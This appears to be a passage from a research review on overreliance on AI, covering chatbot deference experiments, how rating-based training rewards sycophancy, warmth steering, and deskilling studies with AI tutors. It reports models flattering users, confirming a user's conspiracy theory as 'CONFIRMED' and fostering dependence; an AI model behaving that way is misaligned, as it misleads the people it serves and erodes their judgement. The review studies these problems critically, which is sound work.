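In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The other 238 could consult the chatbot. They got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, about 25 points above and 14 points below the people working alone. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, so the effect when they did was presumably larger. In those cases, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

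Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The name may be too harsh. Participants had no warning that the chatbot would be wrong half the time, and people who know it to be good at short puzzles could sensibly follow it without checking. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational. But people without the chatbot did considerably better than those it misled, which shows that some people gave wrong answers to puzzles they could have solved.

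Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason people follow a chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit made them worse at solving puzzles alone, but once they had asked the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% and 74.6%). These results suggest that many people won't use a delay to think.

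Across the experiments, people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were more likely to reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle themselves, while people who trusted AI more were less likely to. These puzzles need no special knowledge, but a patient can't discover a drug interaction by thinking harder. A forcing function would have to send the patient to a reliable source or a pharmacist.

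### Paying for accuracy and giving feedback

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people would reject more wrong answers if they had a reason to try. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
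|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected, after asking | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice followed, after asking | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Puzzles solved, chatbot unavailable | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved, chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved, chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People rejected wrong advice more than twice as often, and they followed right advice slightly more often too. They became more selective rather than warier in general, which is better than most warnings achieve. But they followed more than half of the wrong advice they asked for. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, they solved 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot.

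The same people received both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. That would have required one group with only the bonus and another with only the feedback. The bonus may have made people try harder. The feedback may have too, or it may simply have taught them that this chatbot was unreliable. Greater effort must explain part of the result, because people also solved far more puzzles when the chatbot was unavailable, and knowing about its errors couldn't have helped them there. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that larger payments reduced overreliance in their maze task, so the bonus may well have contributed.

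The distinction matters because a product could give users feedback but could not pay them for accuracy, though an employer could. In ordinary use, however, nobody can give that feedback immediately. To tell a user at once that she has accepted a wrong answer, the system would need to know the right one, and then it should have given her that answer. Real feedback is often late and ambiguous. For example, a patient may recover despite following poor medical advice.

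A programmer, however, can test code within seconds. A company could also give its employees some feedback by mixing cases with known answers into their work and telling them afterwards which errors they had missed. This would only cover errors that someone had already thought of. It would also take up working time, and employees might learn to recognise the test cases.

### Whether people would put up with it

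People may switch off a forcing function or, if they can't, click through it. The participants in these experiments had little opportunity to avoid the interruption and were paid for their time, but someone who has to wait 30 seconds at work can read an email instead of thinking about the question. A company that slows its chatbot down may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

The assumptions check would be especially easy to click through, because any answer let people proceed. Ghosh and colleagues found that participants examined several steps of a plan on average, although they only had to examine one. That is encouraging, but participants could also earn a bonus for good feedback, which may have motivated them. In the interviews, most of the 12 people wanted one or both checks in their everyday tools, while two preferred none by default. Those two thought they were already critical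 enough, which may be true, but people who over-rely might think so too.

A rough calculation shows why people might resent the interruption even if it works. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 20 questions a day and gets one wrong answer, and a 30-second delay before each answer stops her from accepting 16% of the wrong ones, the average reduction in the meal experiment. She waits ten minutes a day and avoids about one error every six days, which is about an hour of waiting per avoided error. That much waiting would be reasonable for questions about prescriptions but absurd for questions about recipes.

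Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only where they are likely to improve a decision, taking into account how uncertain the AI is and how much the user enjoys effortful thought. An interface could also reserve them for subjects where mistakes are serious, which would not require identifying the wrong answers. A hospital, for example, could require them only for a few dangerous drugs. Interrupting users less often should also slow their habituation to the interruptions.

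None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what people learn from repeated use. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average and the writing experiment about an hour, and Shaw and Nave note that their experiments provide only a snapshot. Over time, people might learn where an AI tends to fail or which option lets them proceed fastest. Finding out which would require a study of people who use such a tool every day for weeks.

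## Changing how the model speaks and behaves

Warnings, sources and interruptions are meant to change how people receive a model's answer. Developers can also change the answer itself, by making the model contradict users who are wrong, sound less like a friend, or express doubt. This takes no effort from users, and they can't click through it. But they may go on trusting the model as much as before.

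### How ratings come to reward flattery

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines how developers use human ratings to train a language model. Developers first train a separate preference model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Developers now also use other kinds of training, but human ratings remain central.

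Usually people compare two answers at a time, and the preference model turns their choices into scores with this formula:

Score of A − score of B = ln(share who choose A ÷ share who choose B)

Suppose, with invented figures, that two answers are equally accurate but A agrees with the user, and that 60% of raters choose A. Then A scores ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41, higher. This is a mild preference, but training searches for high scores and so exaggerates it. A common method limits the exaggeration with a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the model's original behaviour. If training continues until nothing more can be gained, it multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by

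(60 ÷ 40)^(1 ÷ β)

With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that agreed half the time would then agree about 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this, but it still makes the model agree more often. It would also increase warmth or a confident tone if raters slightly preferred those.

Raters also judge an answer soon after reading it, before anyone knows how the advice turned out. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) argues that ratings from single conversations are collected when a friendly model is most appealing.

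### Ways to correct the training

Developers can alter the reward, for example by subtracting points when the model agrees with a mistake. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the advantage of agreeing. Half that penalty would leave a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, in favor of agreeing, so the model would still agree 88% of the time. Too large a penalty would make the model contradict users who are right. Developers also need to detect flattery automatically, which is hard when a question has no agreed answer, such as one about a user's quarrel.

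Targeted fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the problem. Developers write conversations in which the user is mistaken, and pair a reply that gives in with one that politely corrects the mistake. Training then makes the model more likely to correct users and less likely to give in. The examples also have to cover replies that contradict the user and flatter them at the same time, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", it has rejected the claim but told the person what they probably hoped to hear.

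Companies also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its model specification and Anthropic does in its constitution. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often generate training examples from such documents. For instance, developers would turn a rule against encouraging dependence into many sample conversations in which the model follows it.

Developers can instead put a rule in the instructions that a model receives with each conversation, but users may be able to override it. Kirk and colleagues instructed two models to be warm or cold, then simulated users who asked for the opposite, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool. The models' warmth scores moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale.

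Steering is harder to override because it acts on the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers with which each layer of the model represents a text. Kirk and colleagues collected pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one cold. Relationship-seeking replies might include jokes, claims of lived experience or signs of personal interest in the user. From almost 16,000 training examples, the researchers found one list of numbers, v, that makes the warm replies more likely when added to the activations and the cold ones more likely when subtracted. They applied it at one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1:

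New activations = original activations + λv

λ sets the direction and strength of the steering. At 0 the model behaves normally, and in the main experiment it is warmest at +1 and coldest at −1. When simulated users asked a steered model to change its manner, its score moved by less than a quarter of a point. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't steer a model they can only reach through a website.

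### Evidence that models changed

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after public complaints about flattery. A BBC headline cited by Cheng and colleagues called the updated model "dangerously" sycophantic. An ordinary update can thus change a model's manner enough for the public to notice, and the company can undo it. But undoing an update only restores the earlier level of flattery. In a preprint of their study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a version of GPT-4o from before that update and readily found disputes in which the model cleared people whom human readers had blamed.

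Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had said yes. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Random guessing would give about the same result, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the models were flattering posters or judging poorly. However, on general questions about personal problems, the models endorsed people's actions much more often than human advisers did, which points to flattery. Developers have since replaced many of these models.

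Steering can reduce sycophancy considerably. Llama's score on a standard test fell from 88.6% at a dose of +1.5 to 36.9% at −1.5. At doses between −1 and +1, most of its other abilities stayed within 2–5% of normal. Kirk and colleagues had trained the steering on warmth rather than agreement, so the two seem to be connected in this model.

Developers as a whole, however, were making their models more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the ratings for relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The typical model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a dose of +0.28.

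### What flattering advice does to users

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of sycophancy on 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had blamed in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

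The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering replies compared with the disapproving ones. The two trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
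| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the imagined disputes, people put more trust in the flattering reply, which contradicted the human consensus. If that consensus was right, flattery caused over-trust. Flattery had a modest effect on trust but a large effect on how people judged themselves. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

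The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference in trust could therefore come from flattery raising it or criticism lowering it. In the live chats, the model was given only the user's side of the dispute, and nobody established who had been right. Some of the people who felt guilty because of the "non-sycophantic" model's replies may have had nothing to apologise for.

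In the first experiment, half the replies had a warm, friendly tone and half a neutral one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends. Making a model sound more formal without changing its verdicts would therefore probably not reduce this harm.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants rated the supposed AI 0.56 points lower on competence and 1.09 points lower on integrity, but its flattery swayed them just as much. A measure that only lowers trust in a model may therefore not reduce the model's influence.

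### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

Cheng and colleagues' participants each used the AI only once, which is too little for dependence to develop. Kirk and colleagues enrolled 2,028 British adults in a four-week trial and asked them to talk to a steered version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday. They randomly assigned each person to one of five steering strengths, from −1 to +1, and to discuss either emotional topics or debates about public policy. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

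The table compares people who used the warm versions (+0.5 and +1) with those who used the cold ones (−0.5 and −1). Differences are in points on scales of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
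| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

Warmth had much less effect on reliance than on whether people saw the model as a friend, and the effect on reliance was only just significant (p = 0.042). People who discussed emotional subjects scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, a larger effect than that of warmth. "Reliance" here means that people said they wanted to discuss problems with the model between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. The trial didn't measure whether any of this was overreliance.

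In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Over the same month, sadness at the end of conversations increased in every group, and faster with the warm versions, though most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

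Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the model over time while liking it less, which they treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who also discussed emotional topics instead of policy. The first estimate is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which assumes in advance that warmth can only increase the risk.

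Most of these effects peaked at a dose of +0.5, and the warmest version produced less attachment than the moderately warm one. The typical 2025 model was closer to that peak than to either extreme, so making it noticeably cooler should reduce attachment.

However, the trial can't show whether warmth leads people to use a model more, because the schedule fixed how often they talked to it. The researchers measured what people intended to do, and at the end offered them a chance to say goodbye to the model, which took some extra time. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the warm and cold versions.

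Steering Llama towards warmth also made it more sycophantic, so some of the attachment in the trial may have come from the model agreeing with users rather than from its friendliness.

### Human-like and mechanical voices

Many people now speak to models aloud, and a human-like voice might make them trust the advice more. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people, mostly under 35, read eight medical cases. For each case, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a scripted recommendation in one of two voices and decided again. One voice had audible breaths and hesitations, and the other was flat and plainly synthetic.

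Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy, but the researchers found no effect on their decisions. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the recommendation contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The results make a large difference in confidence between the voices unlikely, but the estimate for changes of diagnosis is too imprecise to rule one out. Participants also found both voices fairly artificial, so a voice that could pass for human might still have an effect. Because the researchers scored no diagnosis as correct, they could measure how much people followed the advice, but not whether they relied on it too much.

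How participants responded to agreement may matter more than how they responded to the voices. When the recommendation agreed with participants, their average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42. When it disagreed, their confidence fell only from 4.42 to 4.34. The researchers had decided at random which cases would get agreement, so agreement was no evidence that the diagnosis was right. Participants could not have known this, and it ordinarily makes sense to feel more confident when a second opinion matches one's own.

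A sycophantic model undermines that reasoning. Suppose a user answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an honest model answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right 48% of the time and both wrong 8% of the time, so when they agree, the user is right in 48 of 56 cases, or 86%. If the model always agrees, its agreement carries no information, and the user is still right 60% of the time. If the model switches to the user's answer in half the cases where it would have disagreed, the user is right 69% of the time when they agree. Making the model less sycophantic would therefore make users' confidence better justified, even if they reacted to agreement as before.

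### Flattery and dependence in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, looked for harmful patterns in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models rather than the researchers read and rated the conversations. The ratings covered whether a conversation might leave the user with false beliefs, substitute the model's moral judgements for the user's, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. They also covered dependency, up to a severe level at which users say they can't get through the day without the model.

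Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Milder cases were more common, and their frequency varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

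In conversations that risked creating false beliefs, Claude endorsed what the user already thought more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. For example, it declared a theory about a conspiracy against the user "CONFIRMED". Many users asked for this endorsement and then built on it. The researchers also found people who regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and who made comments such as "it wasn't me".

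The rates depend on how well Claude judges conversations. Over 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, from none to severe. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The rates also describe what might happen to users, whereas signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. That figure is probably too low because most people don't come back to report what they did.

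In a separate set of user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that those with at least a moderate risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Even a preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score. Only some users rate conversations, and they may not be typical. Still, together with Cheng and colleagues' experiments, these findings are good evidence that training on immediate approval can reward answers that foster reliance.

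### From less flattery to less over-trust

Changing the model works only if different training or steering makes it flatter less, users then trust it less where it is unreliable, they accept fewer wrong answers as a result, and the improvement lasts. Researchers have measured the reduction in flattery well and the change in trust in part. Cheng and colleagues found lower trust in a disapproving model after a single encounter, but lower trust is an improvement only if trust was too high before.

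None of these studies measured the third step directly. To do so, researchers would need to plant the same errors in a more and a less flattering version of a model and count how many of the errors users accept from each. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the flattering and disapproving replies gave opposite verdicts. The people who read disapproving replies ended up closer to the human consensus, but this may be because they received better advice, not because they examined it more critically.

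A less flattering model could make people less critical in the long run, because an adviser who sometimes disagrees seems independent. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants described the flattering and disapproving models as objective or fair about equally often. The colder versions of Llama also became more appealing over the month. If users learn that a model contradicts them when they are wrong, they may stop checking its answers when it agrees, even if it has only been trained to sound impartial.

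Kirk and colleagues' trial is the best evidence that changing the model can affect what leads to overdependence. Ibrahim and colleagues think that emotional attachment might also make people rely more on a model for practical tasks, but they leave this question to future research. The trial found small increases in both attachment and reported reliance, which fits the idea but doesn't show that one caused the other.

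### What less warmth and agreement cost

Using the colder versions of Llama for four weeks had little lasting downside. People found them about as helpful as the warm versions, and their emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was the same as in the warm groups (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). This rules out all but a very small average benefit from warmth over that period, though some people, such as those with nobody else to talk to, may still have benefited.

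The cold versions had some smaller drawbacks. People felt less understood by them, and their mood after a conversation was 2.5 points lower on a 100-point scale. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A moderately cool model may therefore be better than a very cold one. A mechanical voice does not seem worth using on present evidence, since people found it less pleasant and harder to understand but followed its advice about as readily.

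Making a model less agreeable could do more harm if developers do it crudely. Someone who has decided to leave a violent partner may need a model to tell her plainly that she is right. A model trained to distrust the user's account could make her doubt a sound decision. Cheng and colleagues' disapproving model would have been dangerous in such a case. A fair test of a less sycophantic model should therefore include people who are right and count how often the model talks them out of their position.

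Users may also avoid a model that contradicts them. In the live chats, people were 0.61 points less willing to return to the disapproving model. The remedy can't help someone who switches to a more flattering one. Kirk and colleagues note that major companies now let users choose between a warm and a professional manner. People who want a friendlier model then don't need to look elsewhere, but the users most at risk of becoming attached may be the most likely to choose the warm manner.

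## Preserving users' own skills

A model can be right every time and still leave its users less capable. A pupil who copies 20 correct solutions from a chatbot may have learned nothing. To find out, a researcher has to test her without the chatbot.

Deskilling, strictly speaking, means losing an ability one already had. A pupil who relies on a chatbot instead of learning to solve problems has not lost that ability, but without the chatbot she is just as unable to solve them as someone who has forgotten how. Most of the evidence concerns people who were still learning.

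Nearly everyone does worse when help ends, so a drop at that moment is not evidence of harm. The useful comparison is with people who never had the help:

Effect on skill = unaided score after practising with the model − unaided score after practising without it

Ideally the test comes days or weeks after the lesson, because what people can do ten minutes afterward poorly predicts what they will retain.

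### Fractions and reading after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. (This is Grace Liu, not the Liu who studied conversation logs.) In the first two, people solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fractions, the researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for mistakes.

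| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gaps measured in the first experiment are probably too large. The researchers left out people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could solve that many without knowing fractions. Exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers selected people with a short test before anyone saw the AI. The gap in solving was six points (p = 0.019), down from 17 in the first experiment, and the gap in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Both gaps were statistically significant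 in the reading experiment.

Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't make adults forget how to subtract fractions. The AI group had less practice, which may explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people got used to instant answers, so working alone felt like more effort than before. They tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect may have worn off by that evening.

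After the second experiment, participants in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison was not randomised. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it at all, solved 89% of the final problems, compared with the control group's 77%, even though the two groups had practised in much the same way. These non-users were probably better at fractions or keener from the start, although a pretest of three easy problems showed no significant difference. The same could be true of those who asked for hints.

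### Four weeks of help with false news

A longer study from the MIT Media Lab, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), recruited 105 people and analysed the 67 who finished all three sessions and paid attention. The sessions took place at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each one, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fabricated. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which argued for the correct verdict, and afterwards judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so the study came close to testing help that is always right.

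Participants were 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help than before it. But when they judged new items alone immediately afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. They got worse at spotting fabricated items, while their accuracy on real ones hardly changed.

This is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the decline. No group did the same sessions unaided, so boredom or harder items could also explain the result. Each person judged only four new items per session, from a pool of 49. If people had lost skill, their accuracy at the start of sessions, before the chatbot appeared, should also have fallen. It fell by 6.8 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues think some of the larger decline came from fatigue or from short-term dependence within a session.

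The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that a month of accurate help didn't make people noticeably better at the task. Yet 18 of the 67 people started out sceptical and became more confident that the chatbot was teaching them something, so asking users whether they have learned can't replace testing them.

The conversations also provide some evidence in favour of hints. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people later spotted more fabricated items on their own (r = 0.29, p = 0.047). But the researchers examined about 20 conversational strategies, so a result this close to the 0.05 threshold could easily be chance.

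### A tutor that withholds the answer

The obvious technical remedy is a model that gives hints and leaves the solution to the learner. This partly resembles an interface that forces people to think before a single decision, but the aim is for learners to be able to solve problems later without the model.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the best-known test, which took place in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students from about 50 classes in the ninth to eleventh grades had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. A teacher first reviewed a topic, the students then practised, and finally they took a closed-book exam with a problem similar to each one they had practised.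 Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice:

- No AI: students had their notes and textbook.
- GPT Base: students also had a plain chat interface to GPT-4, much like ChatGPT.
- GPT Tutor: students had the same interface, but hidden instructions told GPT-4 to give step-by-step hints and not the answer. The instructions also contained the correct solution and the mistakes that teachers expected.

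The table gives the average score without AI and, for the other groups, that average plus the estimated effect.

| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam without AI | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. On the exam, GPT Base students scored 17% lower than students who never had AI. GPT Tutor, the guarded version, avoided this harm but did not improve learning. Its estimated effect on exam scores was −0.4 percentage points, and the standard error implies a range of about −3 to +2. Any average benefit was therefore small, although GPT Tutor had raised practice scores by 36 points.

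Students misjudged how the tools affected their learning. The GPT Base group didn't think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group believed they had done better on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used GPT Base as a crutch, and the students' most common message was "What is the answer?" GPT Base might also have harmed learning by teaching wrong methods, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked for it. But the harm was not significantly greater on topics where it made more logical errors. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but students could copy from it just as easily. In the fraction experiments, people did worse afterwards even though GPT-5 had the correct solutions.

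The experiment can't show how much withholding the answer contributed, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' solutions and advice. Measuring that would require testing a version that had the solutions and could reveal them. The exam also came at the end of the same session, so the result doesn't show what students remembered a month later.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identifies six experiments, including the Turkish one, that randomised how learners used the same AI tool. In four, steering learners away from ready-made answers raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations (a measure of how much students' scores vary). In the fifth, students learned no more from a tutor with built-in guidance than from ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice made students paste in questions less often but did not improve their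 exam results.

These figures mostly measure the advantage over unguided use of the tool, not over using no tool. In the Turkish school, steering had an advantage of 0.18 standard deviations only because the plain version had done harm.

### An ordinary assistant, with opposite results

Two experiments with adults gave people the same plain model, GPT-4o, for up to 35 minutes, and reached opposite results.

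In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. All the programmers then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without the assistant had run into more errors while working and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, because some people spent several minutes composing their questions.

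Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to group the participants who had AI by how they used it. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. The study did not test a guarded assistant, the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own methods, so the results do little more than suggest what to test next.

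Contractor and Reyes found that an ordinary chatbot helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. On an unaided test right afterwards, students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the gap was 3.9 points, and the others averaged 50.0%. About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, most often to have a concept explained. Students in this group also spent more of their time reading and searching, and less of it writing.

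The instructions may explain why the results differ. The programmers had to finish as fast as they could, for a fixed fee. The students were told that their main task was to learn, and their pay depended on their performance. Students with and without AI also spent about the same time on the task. Among those who used AI, 61% worked with it throughout, while 9%, a handful of people, used it only to do the work for them. This small group handed in much better essays than students without AI, but had no advantage a week later when writing alone.

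AI help therefore does not necessarily reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. However, many of those studies tested specially designed tutors, so the average is weaker evidence about students who use an ordinary chatbot on their own.

### The study modes that developers ship

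OpenAI and Google now offer everyone something like GPT Tutor. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks questions and gives hints, and Gemini's Guided Learning, which explains ideas gradually and checks whether the user understands them. It adds that nobody had yet systematically evaluated such modes in live classrooms.

OpenAI has since published a study of Study Mode. According to Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, students of microeconomics learned more with it than with traditional methods, but students of neuroscience did not. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the comparison with traditional methods doesn't show whether Study Mode teaches more than plain ChatGPT. In *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*, OpenAI accepts that one exam is too narrow a measure and says that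 a randomised trial of a longer-term measure is under way.

Independent evidence on similar tools is no stronger. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of adding AI help to a maths practice program. After a mistake, students with AI help were more likely to get the next attempt right. On a delayed test, the most encouraging gains were only marginally significant. They appeared when the program combined AI help with a mastery system that aimed for three correct answers in a row, and mainly on material students had practised.

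In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics undergraduates who used a guided model had the highest average on all three quizzes taken without help. On the final exam they scored 14 points above students who used no model, but the interval for that difference, −3 to 31, includes zero. *Beyond Access* also grouped students by how they actually behaved, so the guided group may have contained more diligent students. The guided group showed no consistent advantage during assisted practice, which is another reason not to judge a tutor by the scores students earn while using it.

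Hints from a model can help people learn when they would otherwise have no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 experiment with 274 participants. People who received maths hints from ChatGPT had a learning gain of 17%, compared with about 2% for people who received no help.

### Whether losing a skill does any harm

One objection is that losing these skills doesn't matter if a model is as reliable as a calculator and always available. On this view, the fraction experiments, which tested people without the model, measured an ability nobody will need.

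The objection is right about some skills. Even Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because remembering the exact form of a command matters less when an AI can supply it. But an AI may not always be at hand. Bastani and colleagues give the example of American regulators, who advised pilots to minimise their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Such failures are rare, but pilots need the skill before one happens.

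The main reply is that someone has to judge whether the model's output is right, and that often takes the skill that relying on the model weakens. The debugging result is therefore more worrying than a low quiz score in general, because a programmer must be able to find faults in code to supervise an AI that writes it.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 pieces of code, 50 of them faulty, and that a programmer who knows the subject catches 80% of the faults while one who doesn't catches 30%. Ten faults then get past the first programmer and 35 past the second. If a better model writes only five faulty pieces, those numbers fall to an average of one and 3.5, so the skill is worth much less. It may not justify months of training if the code sorts holiday photographs, but even one extra fault is too many if the code controls the dose from an infusion pump.

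So the reply holds for serious errors, but in other cases it weakens as models improve. None of these experiments showed people faulty AI output and counted how many faults they missed, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that people with lower quiz scores would supervise AI less well. Not everyone has to supervise, either. A patient can rely on a pharmacist's knowledge of drugs, as long as pharmacists still acquire it.

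Liu and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that simple skills are steps towards harder ones. A child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if no adult ever needs to add fractions by hand. This argument is strongest for beginners. Contractor and Reyes report a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This fits the idea that people learn more from a model's work when they already know enough to judge it.

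However, experience may not protect people indefinitely. Rani and colleagues mention a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer unaided after using an AI tool for it. The study was observational, so something other than the tool may have caused the decline.

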